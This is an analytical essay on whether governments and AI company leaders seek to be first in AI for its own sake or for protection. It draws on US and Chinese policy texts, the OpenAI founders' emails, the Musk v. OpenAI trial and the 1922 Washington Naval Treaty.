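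In June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and removes some of Biden's restrictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz describe the memorandum as the security counterpart of a wider agenda that includes keeping American technological dominance over China.

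### Slogans and the people who hear them

Trump's remarks are vaguer than his officials' documents. In a July interview reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", and that the United States was "substantially number one". He was treating first place as a way to win something further, but he didn't say what.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help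 to deal with the risks. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat".

Both men were speaking to voters before an election in which AI had become a major issue, with people in both parties worried about data centres, water and electricity bills. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that if primacy is a national security imperative, the administration can present any slowdown as strategically dangerous. This argument helps the administration whether or not its members believe it, so the fact that they repeat it is weak evidence of what they want.

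The Action Plan also had a domestic audience. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), released the day after the plan, collects praise from business groups. They include soft-drink makers, estate agents and a coal-mining association pleased that the plan would protect existing power stations. An oil and gas workers' group summed up its interest as "Demand = Drilling". Such groups can support an AI race without any view on what would happen to the loser. Framing AI as a race brings together people who want building permits, cheaper power or fewer rules, and a strategy that aimed only for enough AI would attract fewer of them.

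American statements about AI have since become harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called it an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a foreign government could reasonably take an American official's promise to win the super intelligence race literally, even if the official means everyday tools such as chatbots.

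### China's published plans

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the country's main AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. The plan also set targets for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030.

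The industry targets are absolute, so China could meet them however large the American industry became. The 2030 goal is harder to classify. Several countries can be at a "world-leading level" at once, but the plan also says that China should by then be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in a widely used English translation, which is a goal about rank. However, the Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "major" as well as "primary", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could also mean "a major centre", which would leave room for an equally important centre in California.

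Other passages in China's plan are more openly competitive. They call for China to build a first-mover advantage and describe AI as a new focus of international competition. The reasons given are much the same as the American ones, namely growth, competitiveness and national security. The plan also acknowledges that China is behind the developed countries. This makes it hard to tell whether China wants to catch up or overtake them, because both goals lead to the same investments until the gap has closed.

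In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan presents AI as an international public good, gives the United Nations a central role and calls for helping poorer countries build computing capacity and skills. It doesn't claim first place for China, and equal access for all countries is one of its themes. It is the friendliest to sharing of all the major powers' texts. But its audience was foreign governments, and China had less access to advanced chips than the United States. A country that is behind usually gains most from a promise to share, so the plan isn't strong evidence of how China would behave if it were ahead.

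Chinese leaders have been more concerned with using AI at home. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets have an upper limit, unlike a lead over a rival. Two months later, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for greater technological self-reliance and for China to seize the "commanding heights" in the industrial application of AI. The phrase is a military term for a superior position, but here it refers to factories and services.

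### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A country can try to lead the AI industry without trying to build the first superintelligence, but American accounts of the race often treat the two as the same goal. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This recommendation would make most sense if China were also aiming for AGI.

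Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, Chinese leaders neither talk nor act as if they were trying to get there first. They also note that much of the lobbying behind the claim of a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups that had inside knowledge and stood to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

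China's conduct also offers some evidence that it is not secretly racing to build superintelligence first. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a secret race. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He might have worried less about duplicated investment if he believed that whoever built superintelligence first would dominate the century.

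Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side, an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The month before, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal and AGI as only a step toward it. DeepSeek has also made AGI its aim. Alibaba and DeepSeek are companies, but the Chinese state has more influence over its companies than most governments do. In April 2023, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong* AI. The term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a category that would include an ordinary chatbot, so the same sentence can sound visionary or routine depending on the translation.

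China's military plans are mostly secret, and a government trying to win a race to superintelligence might not say so. The lack of public statements is therefore weaker evidence against such an aim than the open release of models, which requires a company to give something up. But open release could also be a competitive move, since a follower can use free products to undercut the leader's prices. The published evidence fits a government that wants a leading industry and independence from American suppliers better than one that has put superintelligence above all else. But most of that evidence predates the rapid advances of 2026, and a government that was sceptical in 2025 could have changed its mind since.

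Uncertainty about whether China is racing affects how to interpret both countries' motives. If China isn't racing, an American government that wanted a lead only for protection would need a smaller one than its documents suggest. But American officials who mistakenly believe that China is racing could still want a large lead for protection.

### A ruler of the world, and a customer

The most famous remark about AI supremacy came from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". People usually quote only that sentence, but he went on to say that a monopoly would be highly undesirable, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

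In his full remark, Putin treated AI as a winner-take-all contest but described the prize as so large that nobody should have it alone, so the slogan is misleading when quoted without the sentences around it. Russia was far behind the United States and China, so he gave up nothing by promising to share, and a country with no realistic chance of a monopoly has good reason to oppose one.

Smaller countries tend to seek autonomy rather than a lead over others. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 set aside up to 2 billion Canadian dollars for domestic computing power. The government wanted to give Canadian researchers and companies reliable access to it and to better protect Canadian data and intellectual property. A country can have enough autonomy, so by these aims Canada would be no worse off if the United States built ten times as many data centres, as long as Canadian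 ones could run what Canadians need.

A shared AI could suit a middle power such as Canada if its share came with real control over its own data. Middle powers can still care about rank, though. South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal it could share with two others. Middle powers' modest goals also reflect their limited resources, so Canada's strategy doesn't show that Canadians would turn down first place if they could reach it.

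### Would parity be enough?

| Text | Position wanted | Would parity do? |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, 2022 | Largest possible lead in advanced chips | No |
| Executive Order 14179, 2025 | More of an undefined "dominance" | Not as worded |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Unchallenged dominance, with allies as users | No |
| US War Department strategy, 2026 | Faster military adoption than any enemy | No |
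| China's AI plan, 2017 | World-leading level by 2030 | As a step for 2020; afterwards unclear |
| China's governance plan, 2025 | Equal access to AI | Yes, on paper |
| Putin's remarks, 2017 | Leadership without a monopoly | Apparently |
| Canada's computing strategy, 2024 | Enough capacity at home | The question doesn't arise |

The American texts mostly imply, rather than state, that the United States would reject parity with China under reliable guarantees. They compare being ahead with being behind and don't discuss such parity, much as the British officer of 1903 never considered that neither side might build a railway. The texts therefore show a preference for being ahead when nobody was offering secure parity, not a decision to reject it.

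The reasons that governments give are even less revealing. Nearly all of them present being ahead as a means to something else, such as security, growth or human flourishing. This doesn't establish that governments are motivated by fear and profit, because an executive order has to serve a public purpose. A government that wanted to be first for its own sake would cite the same reasons.

The size of the lead a government wants may be better evidence of its motive. People who want protection normally stop when they have enough of it, as a householder who fears burglars stops after buying a good lock or two. A government that wants "as large of a lead as possible", or a dominance that nobody can challenge, therefore seems to want something besides safety, unless it is unusually fearful.

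The obvious reply is that nobody knows how large a lead is safe. Suppose the lead a country needs is uncertain and averages two years, with longer requirements steadily less likely, so that a lead of L years is too short with probability e^(−L/2). Suppose also that too short a lead does 100 units of harm and each year of lead imposes a burden of 5 units. If officials knew that two years was enough, they would stop there. Since they don't know, they should extend the lead until doing so reduces expected harm by only 5 units per additional year, which happens at about 4.6 years. If too short a lead would be ten times as harmful, they should extend it to about 9.2 years.

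Uncertainty can therefore make a purely protective government want several times the lead it will probably need. Officials who can't tell whether they need four years or nine may well write "as large as possible". In this example, though, such a government still stops seeking a larger lead at some point. Only a government that also values each extra year of lead for its own sake, at 5 units or more, never stops, because each year is then worth at least as much as the effort to gain it.

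A longer lead can also be dangerous. If each extra year of lead made a rival's preventive attack more likely, adding an expected loss of 2 units, the protective government in the first case would stop at about 3.9 years instead of 4.6. Neither Sullivan nor Hegseth mentions this danger. They may have thought it too small to matter or unsuitable for a public text, but the omission is surprising if safety was the only aim.

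The history of Sullivan's policy favours the protective reading. For years, the United States accepted a lead of a couple of generations in these technologies, and it dropped that limit when officials decided that the threat had grown. A country that always wanted the largest possible lead would have had less reason to set the limit, although exporters' interests may also explain it. Trump's demand for unchallenged dominance has no such history and no stated condition under which a smaller lead would be enough. A protective government could dispel the suspicion that it wants dominance for its own sake by saying what evidence would persuade it to accept less, such as proof that its rivals weren't building superintelligence. None of the American texts includes such a statement.

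## What the leaders of AI companies say about being first

Leaders of AI companies talk about a race as often as governments do, but some have also said whose victory they would accept. Those statements help distinguish wanting protection from wanting to win.

Leaders of AI companies say they want to be first to make the outcome safer, to keep a worse company or country from winning, to capture a market, or simply to win. A shared AI on the right terms could satisfy everyone except those who want to win for its own sake. Most leaders have several of these reasons, so it also helps to ask whether each company would be content if a rival caught up.

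### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

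In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A company that wanted to be first for its own sake could not sincerely promise this, because it would have to give up first place just when first place mattered most. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, so it could technically keep the promise without ever helping anyone. It also wanted to be at the cutting edge, because it thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI turned out. That is a reason to be near the front, though not necessarily first.

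OpenAI also capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors. The company explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and take catastrophic risks in the process. Suppose one of the first investors put in $10 million for a stake that would be worth $4 billion if OpenAI won the whole market and $2 billion if it won half. Without a cap, a guaranteed half of the market is worth as much to this investor as a 50% chance of all of it. With the cap, the investor gets $1 billion in either case, so the guaranteed half is worth twice as much as the gamble. The cap turned a linear valuation of market share into a concave one. It had less effect on the incentives of the organisation as a whole, because any profit above the cap went to the non-profit.

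In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would drop its cap on investors' profits. He said the cap had made sense when there might be a single dominant AGI effort, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". If he meant it, he no longer thought coming second would be ruinous, and so had one less defensive reason to race.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that power will belong either to a handful of companies that control superintelligence or to people in general, and that he much prefers the latter. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. But a company can collaborate with a rival for a while and still hope to beat it afterwards. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that Altman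 no longer promises to step aside.

Altman had described the desire for control more vividly a few weeks earlier, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house. In a blog post quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he blamed the drama between AI companies on a "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", compared its effect to that of the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, and said OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power. Altman knows most of the people concerned, so this is an insider's opinion that some of them want control very badly. But he named nobody, and he had a reason to present OpenAI as the exception, because a lawsuit over its conduct was about to go to trial.

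OpenAI also gives different reasons to different audiences. In 2025, it sent the Trump administration comments on the planned AI Action Plan. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, counts more than 30 mentions of China in those comments and finds that China comes up in every proposal, including one on copyright. Altman doesn't mention China in *Our principles*, which he wrote for the general public. OpenAI presumably didn't stop worrying about China within a year, so the difference probably has more to do with what each audience wanted to hear.

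### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, has described who he wants to win in more detail than any of his competitors. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use the threat of their superior military power and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

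Amodei offers to share AI's output but not control of the AI, and only after the coalition has taken the lead. The offer might still tempt a government that cared only about resources, since by Forethought's figures a country in an even race would accept as little as 1% of the total. But benefits such as better medicine would do little to reassure a ruling party that expected democracy to remove it from office.

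In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that if China could not buy millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Both sides would have such models if China could buy the chips, but he thought the balance might not last, because China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

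Amodei clearly rejects parity, for a protective reason. If he wanted the United States to be first for its own sake, he would not need to argue that equality was unstable. His argument also implies that he could accept an equal China if there were a reliable way to keep its AI out of military use, although he is plainly sceptical that one exists.

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei discussed who might use AI to seize power. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company. His account implies that a victory for Anthropic would not necessarily be safe.

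Critics see a contradiction between Amodei's wish to slow AI down and his wish to beat China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) argues that limits on new models would require cooperation with China, the same country Anthropic wants to deny chips. The two policies are in tension, but they can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while Washington negotiated arms treaties with it. The chip controls do reduce trust, however, and Amodei would need some trust for a joint slowdown.

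Anthropic has also used a commercial argument. In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Someone who believed that would have to race even if they didn't care about rank. Several companies still compete closely in late 2026, so the prediction seems to have been wrong, but it was useful to a start-up that needed to raise billions of dollars quickly. Securities filings have a different bias, because American companies must warn shareholders about serious threats to their business. They list strong competitors as a risk whether or not the chief executive minds coming second.

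### Meta's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, and that safety therefore depends on a balance of power. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which could help one person win undeserved cases if nobody else had one, but would make the courts fairer than they are now if everyone did. He would also like several leading laboratories to build models with different values, so that the models could check each other.

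Someone who wanted dominance could hardly endorse that arrangement. But Zuckerberg still wants Meta to lead. He says most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so if those labs lead, institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals. He also says that competitors copy innovations within months, but that customers always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". Such a market rewards being first, even by a small margin, and a company would compete for that reward even if its managers took no pride in leading.

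Zuckerberg's most interesting reason concerns AI that improves itself. He suggests that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power, it would produce slightly more intelligence than the other 99%. He concludes that Meta and other companies must put enough computing power into self-improving AI to stay competitive, while keeping most of it for their users. This is a security dilemma between companies, because when one puts in enough computing power to protect itself, the others have a reason to put in more.

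Zuckerberg wants America to lead other countries in AI rather than share an even balance with them. He supports export controls and warns that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign ones get ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote his call to "slow geopolitical rivals" as an example of the race narrative. But he concedes that taking longer over safety might be wise if American laboratories were more than a few months ahead, a condition absent from the American policy texts.

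Zuckerberg also writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its models. This concession is real but limited, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he also leaves out advertising, the business that pays for Meta's computers and earned $59.36 billion in a quarter. An agent that knows what billions of people want could be very valuable to an advertising company, so the market motive may be stronger than the essay suggests.

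### Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that he would like the final stages of AGI research to take place in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. Someone who wants to be first could still support a pause, because it could preserve their lead, but it's hard to see why someone who wanted sole control would propose a jointly owned laboratory. Neither idea was an available option at the time, so he gave up nothing by endorsing them.

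Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after calling for a pause in AI development. He said that AI was coming whatever he did, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He had given a similar reason for leaving OpenAI five years earlier when, according to OpenAI, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. Someone who would rather participate than watch cares about his own role as well as the result, and might turn down a passive share of an excellent system that others had built. But he could take part or provide competition without finishing first.

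Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, cares about a different kind of standing. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that China could not remain a follower forever and should contribute original research. He described giving models away as a cultural act that earned respect, and thought that secrecy would protect a company's lead only briefly. Several laboratories could earn this respect at once, without depriving anyone else of AI.

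Other Chinese chief executives have said that they want to build AGI, but Transformer notes that they have far less money than their American rivals. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar quoted in the same article, thinks that Americans tell a heroic story about one laboratory carrying humanity into a new era, and that such stories are rare in China. If he is right, American founders may have more reason than Chinese founders to want the glory of being first.

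| Company | Main reasons for wanting to lead | Would it accept an equal rival? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Safety and broad benefits | Yes, and it would help a careful one |
| OpenAI, 2025 comments | To keep Chinese AI from prevailing | Not a Chinese one |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Wide access to AI | Yes, in principle |
| Anthropic | To prevent military dominance by autocracies | Not an autocracy |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and science | Apparently |
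| Meta | Customers, individual power, American leadership | Other laboratories, but not China |
| xAI | To take part and to check Google | Apparently |
| DeepSeek | Original research and respect | Apparently |

### The founders' private emails

Private messages are better evidence of motive than essays, because the writers aren't addressing voters or customers. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought many of the founders' early emails into court. To damage Musk's case, OpenAI (2024) published a selection with some passages blacked out, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reported the most important email.

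OpenAI's founders were initially afraid that Google would be first. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk told a colleague that Google's DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress because he thought its aim was for one mind to rule the world.

By the summer of 2017, the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars and agreed to set up a for-profit company. They then argued about who would control it. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were apparently willing to let Musk have nearly full control for two or three years. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, they insisted only on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed.

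Musk wanted more than half the shares, initial control of the company and the post of chief executive. But in an email that September he described how his control would shrink. He could appoint four directors and the other founders three. As the board grew to about sixteen, his influence would fall to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that he and the other founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board was truly against them.

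That suggests Musk might have settled for a guaranteed share of decision power, but he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, preserving his majority. The other founders could have blocked new directors too, but they had no reason to want a small board that he controlled. So the dispute was partly about commitment, as in Powell's account of war. Musk could promise to give up control later, but nothing in the rules would have made him do so.

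On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how important control was to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that since Musk feared Hassabis might create one, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

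One detail in their email comes closest to showing a wish for position in itself. They reminded Musk that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he had told them he hated the job. Someone who dislikes a job but wants others to see him holding it seems to value the status. But this is his opponents' summary of what he had said, and being visibly in charge can also help a leader raise money or settle arguments. OpenAI says Musk gave a practical reason for wanting the shares, that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

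Brockman and Sutskever were also suspicious of Altman. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, noted that his reasons had changed, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns. So the four founders had at least three motives between them (money, control and fear of Google), and they couldn't reliably tell which one was driving a colleague they had worked with for almost two years.

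People who feared a dictatorship could still want a very large lead. In July 2017, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI should have the best results every year and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. His reason was instrumental, because he wanted the chance to set the conditions in which AGI would begin. A competitor who saw the plan would still have had good reason to be alarmed.

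In January 2018, Musk warned that everyone except Google would become irrelevant unless OpenAI changed course. Brockman replied that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the reverse slogan, "better dead than red", to describe officials who would accept disaster rather than defeat. Brockman's private reply is strong evidence that he didn't want to win simply for its own sake. But he also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he saw a competitive advantage in a reputation for not racing.

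### What the trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Altman testified that the co-founders had felt no one person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said that Musk had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If that is true, fear of Google in 2017 does not easily explain it. It suggests that Musk wanted lasting control, or at least trusted his family more than a board.

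Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected when Altman and Brockman let it overshadow the non-profit and make them rich (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning the safety of Musk's AGI plans. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026).

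By then Musk owned a competitor and Altman ran the company he was suing, so each gained from making the other look power-hungry. Each side also chose quotations that suited its case. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's private journal. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) explains that the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, which left his main accusations undecided. The 2017 emails are better evidence than the 2026 testimony because the people who wrote them were not yet trying to win a lawsuit.

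### "If not us, someone worse"

In public and in private, these leaders most often justify being first by saying that someone worse would win otherwise. Altman said this about Google, Musk about DeepMind, Amodei about the Chinese Communist Party and Zuckerberg about laboratories that serve institutions. This justification is about a rival's values or competence, not about wanting to be first for its own sake, but it can lead to the same refusal to share.

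Suppose a company values each unit of control at 1 in its own hands and at r in its rival's, where r is close to 1 for a rival it trusts and below 0 for one it expects to do harm. Its valuation is still linear, so it is indifferent between half of a shared AI and a coin toss for the whole. But it may think its odds in a race are better than even. If it has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.1 × (1 − r) more than taking half, before subtracting the drawbacks of the race. Suppose those drawbacks amount to 0.05. Against a trusted rival with r at 0.9, racing gains the company only 0.01 before the drawbacks, so it should take the half. Against a rival with r at −1, racing gains it 0.2 before the drawbacks, so it should race. The company's odds, the drawbacks and its desire for rank are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its opinion of the rival.

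A company may also prefer gambling for everything to sharing with a dangerous rival, if the rival could do most of its harm with only a partial share. Suppose a rival with half of an advanced AI could cause a disaster worth −0.6 to the company, and could do no worse with all of it. An even split is then worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to the company. A coin toss for everything is worth 0.2, because the company has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing, worth −0.6. Amodei's argument against parity with China has roughly this form. To an observer, he would seem to have a winner-take-all preference, even if he would gladly share power with a government he trusted.

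We can test a claim like this by asking whether the speaker would accept another winner. Someone who sincerely fears bad winners should be relieved when a good rival pulls ahead, rather than finding fault with every rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter passes this test on paper. Amodei's position passes in part. He wants a coalition of democracies to lead rather than Anthropic alone, but he also wants Anthropic to be among the leaders.

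Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. The founders may all have been sincere, and some may have been right about the existing leaders. But each new company added a competitor to the race, which usually raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If each company judges all the others unfit, none will share, even if nobody involved cares about being first.

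### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the race. *When the chips are down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, April 2026) examines how technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote their policies. One co-author wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the same research.

In 2018, Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. The head of Palantir, a defence contractor, said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024, a Californian bill would have required safety tests for powerful models. Its opponents, whose website was funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen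 Horowitz, warned that the bill would help China take the lead.

*The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. But Musk also raised China privately, in the founders' emails that July. After reading about Beijing's AI plan, he warned his colleagues that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. So at least one founder worried about China even when he wasn't talking to officials, though he was worried about theft rather than a Chinese Manhattan Project.

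Companies also tend to define winning, and recommend policies for achieving it, in ways that suit their business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says the United States will win by keeping chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both may be sincere, but they can't both be right if they are describing the same race.

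Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close links to Anthropic and appears in the article among the groups that shaped President Biden's policy. The author discloses this and allows that some people who promote the race story have legitimate concerns. The research is therefore good evidence that the story benefits those who tell it, but weaker evidence of what any one leader believes. If anything, it suggests that companies overstate how much they want to win, since a firm that warns of defeat by China may only want a building permit or lighter regulation.

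Competition law distorts the record in the opposite direction. American companies can't lawfully agree to divide a market, so a chief executive who would be content with half of it has good reason not to say so.

### What a love of winning would sound like

A leader who wanted to be first for its own sake would object to a rival's success even if the rival was just as careful, shared the proceeds equally and could never use its lead against anyone. None of the leaders makes that objection in the public statements above.

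We should not expect leaders of AI companies to say publicly that they want to be first for its own sake, because saying so would put off recruits, regulators and partners. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a particular leader has this preference, and that only one in twenty people who have it would ever admit it in public. If the leader never admits it, the chance falls only to about 29%. If instead half of such people would reveal it in private emails, and we have read the leader's emails and found nothing, the chance falls to about 18%. The founders' private correspondence is therefore better evidence than their public essays.

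In that correspondence, the signs of wanting something for its own sake have more to do with control and status within a company than with beating other companies. Musk wanted everyone to know that he was in charge, and Altman wanted a title for reasons his colleagues couldn't understand. Such people might accept half the income from a shared AI and still fight over who directs it. A fixed share of the votes might not satisfy them either, although Musk once said 25% would be enough.

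OpenAI's charter is still the clearest statement by any of these companies that it could be acceptable for another developer to build advanced AI first. It dates from 2018, when OpenAI was a small non-profit with much less to give up.

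## What states and companies did when sharing was on offer

Governments and companies have sometimes had to choose between sharing something valuable and competing for it. To interpret their choices, we need to know what each side could expect without a deal. A government with a 95% chance of winning a whole prize may turn down half of it even if it doesn't care about rank, and one that expected to lose gives up very little by accepting half. We learn more when a party takes an equal share although it could probably have won, or refuses one although it would probably lose.

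### Five, five and three

On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, half still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The treaty that followed in February limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of such ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. One of its stated aims was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

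The United States was the most likely to win a naval race. It had the largest economy, and its building programme would probably have given it the world's strongest fleet within a few years. It accepted a tie with Britain anyway, mainly because Congress was reluctant to pay for a race in peacetime. Britain had been the strongest naval power for more than a century, but it owed the United States large war debts and could not match American shipbuilding. It should have preferred a tie to second place even if it cared only about rank.

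Japan had the worst prospects, and its navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget. It asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its cables, so Hughes knew it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted that figure and in return got the limits on American bases in the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet, and that Hughes gave up little because Congress would not have paid for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan in 1922 evidently cared more about safety near home than about rank.

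Some Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at the conference, held that a sovereign country had a right to equality, and officers who agreed with him gained control of the navy in the early 1930s. In 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all. The United States and Britain refused, because their ships had to cover several oceans and equal fleets would have made Japan the strongest power in East Asia. Japan then gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and its delegates walked out of another conference in London on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders did not warn of the danger, because they were convinced they would win any race that followed.

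By 1941, Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall to about 30% of American strength by 1944. Japan had given up a treaty that allowed it 60% and entered a race it was likely to lose badly.

Fear explains part of that choice. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and had more reason than before to expect a conflict with the United States. Some officers also hoped that bigger guns would make up for having fewer ships. But the navy had long calculated that 70% was enough to defend its home waters, so its insistence on 100% suggests the inferior ratio had become intolerable in itself.

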